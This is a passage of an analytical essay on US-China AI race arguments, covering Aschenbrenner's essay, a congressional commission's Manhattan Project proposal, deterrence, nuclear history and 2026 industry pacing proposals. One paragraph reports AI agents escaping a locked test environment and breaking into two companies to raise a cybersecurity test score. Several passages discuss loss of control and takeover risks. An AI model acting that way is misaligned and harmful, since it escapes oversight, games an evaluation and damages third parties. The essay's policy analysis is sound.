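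Amodei's best reply would be that a lead gives researchers time to solve the control problem. A lead of 24 months could save everyone if they need another 18 months and the leader stops to use the time. If they need ten years, the entente only determines which country loses control first. Neither man can know how long researchers will need, but the strategy is good only if the problem turns out to be fairly easy.

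A different complaint followed Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned at length about the Chinese Communist Party. One critic objected that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another. By stressing hostility to China, the critic argued, he was helping to create the danger he feared. The critic also thought Amodei should have asked whether China's government is aggressive, since a government can be autocratic at home without threatening other countries.

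The distinction is fair, although China's missile exercises around Taiwan in 2022 suggest that Americans have reasons to worry about China beyond its form of government. The charge about the security dilemma is harder to answer. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic considers whether controls might encourage China to make its own chips, and replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make enough. But the security dilemma concerns what China would want to do once it concluded that the United States meant to keep it permanently behind, and Anthropic's reply covers only what China is able to do.

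### Can a policy against a close race provoke one?

Export controls probably make China more willing to race but less able to. People who disagree about the policy often focus on different effects.

There is reasonable evidence that the chip controls reduced China's ability to develop AI. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is a main limit on their progress. One of them described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". In China, the claim that the controls are futile comes mainly from officials and state media, who have an obvious interest in persuading Americans to lift them.

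US chip export controls have so far provoked a contest over chips and minerals more clearly than they have made China willing to race to AGI, the reaction that critics of race talk fear most. The Wire China describes a cycle of retaliation after October 2022 in which China restricted exports of more and more critical minerals, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also describes an "action-reaction dynamic". The Cipher Brief argues that the controls gained time but pushed Chinese companies to make progress with fewer chips. Yet four years after the controls began, China still has no visible crash programme for AGI.

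American capabilities may alarm China as much as American policies do. After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. If Beijing does start to race, a model like Mythos could be the reason, regardless of what Anthropic had written about democracies keeping a lead.

Loosening the controls has not shown whether they caused China's push for self-reliance either. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to sell China better chips, but the five-year plan China adopted the following March still devoted a section to technological self-reliance. Beijing may have wanted self-reliance all along, as Anthropic believes. Or the controls may have convinced it not to depend on American suppliers, in which case selling it more chips now would not change its mind.

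If the United States shut off smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation, and Chinese models then fell a year behind, Anthropic would be right about what has kept them close. If they stayed a few months behind, the Cipher Brief's account of Chinese ingenuity would look more plausible. The way Chinese leaders justify large AI projects to each other would help show whether the policy was making China race, but those discussions are secret. If the leaders cited jobs and growth, that would count against the critics, while talk of an American plan to lock in a lead would count heavily in the critics' favour.

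The claim that a lead makes the leader more careful is easier to test, because the US government makes many of its decisions in public. If Anthropic is right, the government should become more willing to require precautions as the country's lead over China grows.

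## Did safety advocates encourage national AI projects?

Anthropic wants private companies to build powerful AI while the government protects their lead over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described something closer to a wartime project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence. He thought the danger of losing control of the technology was one of the best reasons for the government to take charge.

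Aschenbrenner can reasonably be called a safety advocate. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he then founded Situational Awareness LP, an AI investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion. In his essay, he predicted trillions of dollars of public spending on chips and electricity, so he may profit if people act on it. But anyone who sincerely expected that spending would probably invest the same way, so the fund is weak evidence about his motives.

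### Why fear of losing control became a reason to hurry

Aschenbrenner argues for racing in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence might compress decades of military research into a few years, so a country that reached it one to three years before its rivals could be as far ahead of them as the coalition was of Iraq.

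He then argued that China could catch up. It builds power stations much faster than the United States does, and he thought its spies could easily steal American algorithms, or even a finished model. Yet he did not claim that China was already racing. He thought Chinese models were no better than those of America's second-tier companies, and wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. He advised assuming that it would. In an assurance game, a government that follows this advice treats the chance that its rival will hold back as close to zero, so it should race whatever the true chance is.

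Aschenbrenner's safety argument is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He expected this danger to be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when developers might need to stop for six months or move much of their computing power from improving the AI to making it safe. He thought a country two years ahead could do this, "cashing in" part of its lead, but one only two months ahead would be too frightened of its rival to slow down.

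In Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology. He thought an earlier treaty would fail because a country could gain too much by cheating. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret extra ones would have made little difference. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first country to cheat would gain an enormous advantage.

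This is a serious objection to a treaty, but his own forecast weakens it. He expected the largest computing cluster to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of electricity, and inspectors could hardly overlook a cluster of that size. His argument would be stronger later, because better algorithms will probably one day make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, as Rendall and colleagues concede.

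Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires China to do nothing while the United States completes a weapon that could disarm it. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its rules, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could produce a dictator in America. Like Anthropic's plan, his also depends on the US government wanting to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

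### The project he foresaw

Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) rather than be nationalised, and to work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power. He compared the likely change of mood to that of March 2020, when Americans went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks.

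He preferred this to private development because he thought that only a government could protect the technology from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should personally command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argued that competition might push every company to hurry through the intelligence explosion, whereas a single project could wait.

Aschenbrenner's own example shows how hard waiting would be. He imagined officials who see warning signs in the newest system and consider delaying the next one by three months, just as intelligence reports say that China has stolen the current model and is speeding ahead. By then there would be no lead left to allow a delay. He admitted that he wasn't confident a government would handle this competently, only that a start-up would do worse.

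Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction, and that the project was coming whether people liked it or not. *Against Aschenbrenner* rejects this description, arguing that he made the dangerous world he described more likely by presenting superintelligence as a matter of national security. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that the world had failed to deal with threats to all humanity because governments treated them as threats to their own nations. The criticism is at least partly fair, because telling officials that a project is inevitable and that starting early would be better is advice as well as prediction.

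*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the forecast that there will be a national AI project. The Manhattan Project could keep its secrets because making a bomb required huge industrial plants that few countries could build. The post discusses which step in making AGI the United States could stop China from copying. One possibility is the software that helps a language model plan and use tools, but a few engineers at the start-up where the author works built a good version in a few months. Chips are a better candidate, and the government can restrict them without taking over any laboratory.

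Some researchers have prepared for a government project without asking for one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the United States took direct control of AGI development, and identifies seven features that would make such a project less dangerous. This work could help prevent a disaster if the project went ahead, but it could also make the project seem more normal, which is a risk of most contingency planning.

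### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended almost exactly what he had predicted. The top recommendation in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others.

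The commissioners approved the report unanimously, which its chairman, Robin Cleveland, attributed at the launch to a strong bipartisan consensus on China (*Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, 2024). Cleveland's speech covered unsafe imports, export controls and investment rules, but did not mention AGI. The report had 32 recommendations, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that every commissioner cared about the one on AGI.

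The evidence on China is in a chapter of the report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It shows that China wanted to be strong in AI and that it was behind:

| Subject | What the commission reported |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind the leaders in mass production |
| Computing power | The United States led, and Chinese companies struggled to get enough of the best chips |
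| AI models | Alibaba's chairman put Chinese companies at least two years behind |
| Government policy | The AI+ initiative aimed to spread digital technology through traditional industries |
| Armed forces | Of almost 2,000 military contracts from 2020, 119 seemed directly related to AI |

The military contracts were mostly for things like self-driving vehicles, surveillance and maintenance. Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission described Chinese censorship rules that might hold back the country's chatbots, and quoted the head of Baidu complaining that China had "too many" language models and was wasting computing power on them. None of this suggests a crash programme for AGI, and the AI part of the chapter does not discuss whether China had one.

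The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the report on the day it came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support that claim. Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. Lovely compared the episode to the missile gap.

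He also found mistakes that made him doubt the authors' expertise. They wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. They defined AGI both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the smartest people at everything, so it is unclear when the project would have succeeded.

One reader objected that these slips didn't matter, since somebody can be vague about the details of AI and still be right that AGI would change the world. The reader also pointed out that Lovely himself relied partly on China's 2017 plan, which is weak evidence of what its leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself informative. His argument is stronger, because a commission whose job is to warn Congress about China had every reason to include signs of a Chinese AGI project if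 it knew of any.

The commission could answer that it didn't need them. It argues in its chapter that whichever country leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power, which would be a reason to build AGI first even if China were doing nothing. But hurrying would make sense only if somebody else was racing or soon would be. Helberg made that assumption in an interview, but the commission gave no evidence for it in the report.

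### Did the essay lead to the recommendation?

The timing and vocabulary suggest a possible link between Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's report. He had written that officials would soon be asking whether the country needed an "AGI Manhattan Project". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the essay was reportedly influential in American policy circles. Some safety advocates blamed themselves when the report appeared. One wrote that many important people had read the essay, but that the groundwork predated Aschenbrenner's involvement.

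Good evidence supports that last point. The commission says its chapter drew on expert consultations, open sources and a hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Helberg gave an opening statement at that hearing on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay came out. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predates the essay, since Sam Altman had used it for his own plans in 2015 and about China in 2017.

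Helberg was a senior adviser to the head of Palantir, one of the companies that had long used competition with China to argue for more military spending on AI. He had reasons to favour a large programme whether or not he had read Aschenbrenner. Nobody seems to have published a draft, an email or a statement from a commissioner showing that the essay changed the recommendation, though there is no proof that it didn't. The best guess is that the essay made talk of AGI more respectable in Washington and that this helped the commission.

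If the commissioners did borrow from Aschenbrenner, they left out the part about safety. In their recommendation, they call for speed, scale and priority but do not mention pausing, testing or using a lead to research how to control AI.

### What other safety advocates wanted

A national AI project does not have to be a race. In a May 2023 article for Politico, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, partly to stop the leading companies from racing each other. He wanted the government to have these companies share their plans in confidence and work together on keeping AI under control. They would train and test the riskiest models in secure government data centres.

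Hammond and the commission borrowed the same name, but his project was meant to find out how to control advanced AI, even if building it took longer, while the commission's was meant to ensure that America built it first. The same data centres and staff could serve either purpose, and a later president could change the project's instructions. Hammond's proposal may therefore have helped people take the idea of a government AI project seriously without giving him any control over its purpose.

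The strongest rejection of a national race came from people who were partly responsible for the race narrative. *Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who had bought the advertisement about "the AI War" two months earlier. They argued that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm China, which would respond before the project was finished.

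They proposed deterrence instead, and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might start with spying and hidden sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if nothing else worked, bomb the data centres. Because each government would know this, none would try. The three men still wanted the United States to compete, for example by making more chips at home, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls their proposal probably the most widely discussed one for preventing an AI race from ending in conflict.

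Deterrence works only if governments can tell what their rivals are doing, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Satellite images can reveal a missile silo but not how close a program is to superintelligence. A government could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and bomb a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Careless talk about a race would be especially dangerous then, since a chief executive who boasted of being months from superintelligence to impress investors might convince a foreign general to attack.

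Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments would carry out the threat. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many officials still consider superintelligence science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Officials might take a similar risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way in the other country.

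### What Washington did with the idea

Congress has not created the programme the commission asked for. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea was gaining influence but had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy. Most American officials wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which doesn't require rushing to build superintelligence.

The largest project of the following months was private: Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares its cost with the Manhattan Project's and treats it as a step towards a similar project. It is a step only in scale, because Stargate's owners can sell its computing power to any buyer the law allows.

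On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for science and to automate experiments in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and biotechnology. The order did not require anyone to build AGI, merge the AI companies or move their researchers to a secret site.

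The White House adopted the language of the Manhattan Project, but the Genesis Mission looks more like an ambitious science programme than like the project Aschenbrenner predicted. His prediction that officials would step in once AI could break into critical systems was more accurate. In June 2026, after Mythos had shown that kind of ability, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks. But the companies still compete with each other and answer to their shareholders, and the government has less need to build a model itself if it can order companies to withdraw theirs.

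### Could a country win by racing?

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues against Aschenbrenner from his own premises. It identifies only three situations in which the United States could race without risking a Chinese attack on the unfinished project. In the first, China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. In the second, the project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size. In the third, China expects to win the race itself, in which case the United States could lose.

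They make a similar argument about control. A lead would be decisive only if the technology improved too suddenly for anyone else to keep up, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be equally dangerous to the country that built it. Even if its operators kept control, they would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, and a hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to object.

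A racing country would have to get past all these dangers one after another. If, for illustration, it had an 80 per cent chance each of avoiding war, keeping control and remaining a democracy, it would have only about a 50 per cent chance of managing all three. Racing can therefore be a bad bet even when the odds at each stage are good.

Katzke and Futerman are less convincing about how countries could avoid a race. They think countries could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That assumption is natural if a government builds it in the desert, but much weaker if a company builds it in the same data centres that serve its customers, as the leading companies would do today. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

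Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, put less weight on any single disaster. They list five, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI takes power from humans.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
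- People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

Someone who finds the idea of machines taking over the world far-fetched can still worry about war or dictatorship, so refuting one of these risks does little to support racing. The argument against racing depends on the claim that hurrying makes most of the risks worse. That seems right for war and misalignment, where time and trust help. It is less clear for the gradual surrender of decisions to AI, which could happen just as easily in an unhurried, peaceful world because AI is convenient.

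They also take the arguments for racing seriously. If AI cures diseases, people benefit from having it sooner. And if safety research needs the newest models, as OpenAI and Anthropic say, slowing down AI would slow down that research too, so an extra year might add little to it. But racing takes researchers and computing power away from safety, so it could still leave less time to use what safety researchers learn.

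*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published by Rendall and colleagues in October 2026, describes three risks: that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI. The first is the weakest argument of the three against racing, because a country that stays out can also fall behind. It counts against racing only if racing makes the rival speed up, which Rendall and colleagues think could happen with China.

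Their argument about war doesn't depend on superintelligence working as promised. Generals who merely feared that AI could find their submarines might prepare to launch their missiles on shorter notice. Governments might let AI take part in decisions about nuclear weapons to save time, and the weaker side would be the most tempted to do so. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would also raise the value of a place the two countries might already fight over.

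On losing control, they cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40 per cent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the one with the lowest standards may move first. Even a government that wins by being careful has to worry about a careless competitor, so they recommend that China and the United States work together on safety research, which would make whoever finished first more likely to know how to control the result. This seems the most practical of their proposals, because neither country would have to trust the other to stop.

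### The case for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends the opposite view in *Racing toward clarity*, her chapter in a 2025 collection on the AGI race from RAND and Perry World House. She argues that building AGI faster could make the world more stable. Wars often start because two governments disagree about which is stronger. As long as nobody knows what AGI can do or who will have it first, each side can imagine the worst, and getting through that period quickly would leave less time for a fatal mistake. Rendall and colleagues also cite her among writers who think AI itself could help keep the peace, since it might reason more calmly than frightened people in a crisis.

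A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if racing doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each uncertain year carries a 2 per cent risk of war. Over ten years the total risk is about 18 per cent. If racing shortens the period to four years but raises the yearly risk to 5 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent, so racing has not made war less likely. If the yearly risk rises only to 3 per cent, the total falls to about 11 per cent and Kreps is right.

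The effect of ending the uncertainty also depends on what people learn. If AGI turns out to spread quickly and nuclear weapons still deter attacks, everyone can relax. If it becomes clear that one country is about to dominate the others, ending the uncertainty is dangerous, because the losers will know they have only a few months left to act. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if Aschenbrenner is wrong about decisive advantage, and people who believe him can't easily use it.

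### The race against a German bomb

Everyone in this dispute refers to the Manhattan Project, and the project's history is a better test of the analogy than its reputation. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would build a bomb, and in August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger. Aschenbrenner treats Szilard as a model for people who see a technology coming before everyone else. He recounts that officials were slow to listen, that they gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and that the United States didn't begin a full-scale effort until December 1941.

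His account of the project's origins stops there and omits what Germany did next. Germany did have a uranium programme, so the fear was reasonable. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and in June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, settled for modest research on a reactor. Neither side knew that the Americans were expanding their project at about the time the Germans were scaling theirs back.

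The Allies sent a scientific intelligence mission, Alsos, into Europe behind their advancing armies. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German programme. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more certainty, so Alsos kept searching until the spring of 1945, when it found a small experimental reactor that had never worked.

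The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using the bomb there. The government had spent most of the project's eventual cost of $2 billion and would have to explain the spending to Congress. Many scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany no longer seemed to be a danger, but hardly anyone followed him. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

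By then Szilard had changed his mind about what the United States should do. That July he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States first made its surrender terms public and Japan refused them. The petition never reached Truman. Szilard had done more than anyone to interest the government in the bomb, but he had no say in how the government used it. That ought to worry safety advocates who hope to start a national project and then steer it.

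American fear of a German bomb did not push Germany into a race, because the Germans didn't know what the Americans were doing. The Soviet Union did find out, and it needed no public talk of a race to start building a bomb. In 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies confirmed it, and the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to order a crash programme that produced a Soviet bomb in 1949.

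The history of the bomb is also evidence about Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead. He writes that the United States led on nuclear weapons and used its position to get other countries to accept limits, and he calls this the only path "that's been shown to work". But the United States failed to get an agreement while it had a monopoly. In 1946 it offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its weapons until the controls were in place. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, 19 years after the American monopoly ended, when five countries had the bomb.

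## What happened when AI companies asked to slow down?

The Soviet Union did not trust the American offer of 1946. Eighty years later, a leading AI company offered to hold back if its rivals did the same, and its offer met similar distrust.

### June: a conditional offer

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they wrote that this had not happened yet and might never happen. But the length of task that models could reliably finish was doubling about every four months, up from every seven, and Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (They admitted that counting lines of code overstates the gain.)

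Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. They said that Anthropic would help develop systems for companies to check on each other, which nobody had yet built. If these existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Their article was more cautious than Fortune's (2026) report that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause.

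The companies acknowledged that a coordinated pause would be hard to arrange. A company that paused alone would only change who was ahead, so several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly kept going could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what should trigger a pause and what should end it.

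This mixes the two games described earlier. Anthropic said it would hold back if others did, as a player in an assurance game would. But it called its rivals' temptation to cheat "enormous", which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. If the other developers feel as Anthropic says it does, inspections only have to reassure them that others are holding back, whereas catching developers who would cheat whenever they could is much harder.

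Many of the first objections were about money. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing three days earlier, just after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the figures Anthropic used to warn of danger also advertised its technology to investors. It also reports that David Sacks accused the company of wanting government intervention to protect its position against cheaper open models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's article a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence showed people programming faster with AI rather than AI improving itself.

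The listing is weak evidence of a motive. Investors don't usually pay more for a company that might stop improving its product, although Anthropic would stop only if its competitors did. Five days after the article came out, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The release was consistent with its offer, since nobody had met the conditions, but it shows how little the offer committed the company to.

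### July: the petition

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused its training because of the incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

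A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison gives 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) also lists Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of safety.

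The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark had told the BBC in the spring that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and these tools would be the brake. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, and they left open when the tools should be used.

The petition also cited a race as its main reason for involving governments. Its signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any single laboratory from slowing down. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. Before the June article, he had dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing", so the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have changed his mind, or at least his public position.

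Shortly before he signed, Amodei warned in a statement on open-weight models, quoted by Willison, that authoritarian governments might build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". An official in Beijing following the company that month would have read both that China must not get ahead and that everyone should learn to slow down together.

### September: the call to slow down

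On 12 September Amodei went further and asked for a slower pace immediately. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

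He also said he had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their dangers, in his view, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could study plenty of real misbehaviour in current models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

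- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law got in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that everyone was complying.

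Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Trump answered the next day, at his golf course in Ireland. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", but he conceded that "we could put guardrails". Within days he was calling the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

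Hsiao also reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. These are Hsiao's paraphrases, so they convey the general position behind each answer better than its exact meaning. The European answer seems to misread the proposal, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The American and Chinese answers contradict each other, because a slowdown of American companies could hardly be both a gift to China and a way to contain it, unless the terms bound one country much more than the other. Amodei had left those terms open.

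### From the White House to a hotline

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

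Two weeks after calling the slowdown a conspiracy, Trump accepted some of the oversight that Amodei wanted, but not the slower pace. The same month, around a state visit that Trump hosted, the United States and China agreed to set up the dialogue on superintelligence described earlier and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. By early December, the two countries had not announced any agreement to limit that speed.

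The outside evaluators produced an early result in November, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

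Anthropic has a good reason to keep such secrets, since publishing them could speed up the race. But its June offer depends on companies being able to check on each other. If its rivals can't see the evidence, they have to trust METR's judgement, and a Chinese company or ministry would have little reason to trust an American evaluator that Anthropic had let in. An agreement between the US and China would probably need inspectors both sides accept and a way for them to confirm a slowdown without learning how the models work.

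### How slow is slow?

Even companies that want to slow down need to agree on what to measure. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that it would be difficult to get all the leading developers to agree on one.

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to lower pretraining loss below a certain level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he knew they would help competitors see where the company stood.

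A common limit on loss per token could affect companies unequally, because they divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one company cuts the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. A rule to stop training when loss per token falls below 1 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026) warned in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a naive comparison would put Anthropic in the second company's position, because its models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per word or per character instead.

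Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, described a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but could still do almost anything. They thought a limit on pre-training perplexity would be good, but not as good as other proposals.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which disclosed the company's own loss figures in return and explained why they were not enough. Kaplan's main objection was that loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored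 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan added that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce AI that pursues the wrong goals. He also wanted developers to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already begun publishing some figures about its own research in September. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect those figures to change if companies coordinated a slowdown, which would give outsiders something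 to check.

Two competitors had now shown each other data that laboratories rarely share. Such exchanges build trust in an assurance game, but they also carry the risk identified in *Racing to the Precipice*, that teams may take more chances to win once they learn how close they are. Neither company had said at what level it would stop.

### Did the race argument come back to hurt them?

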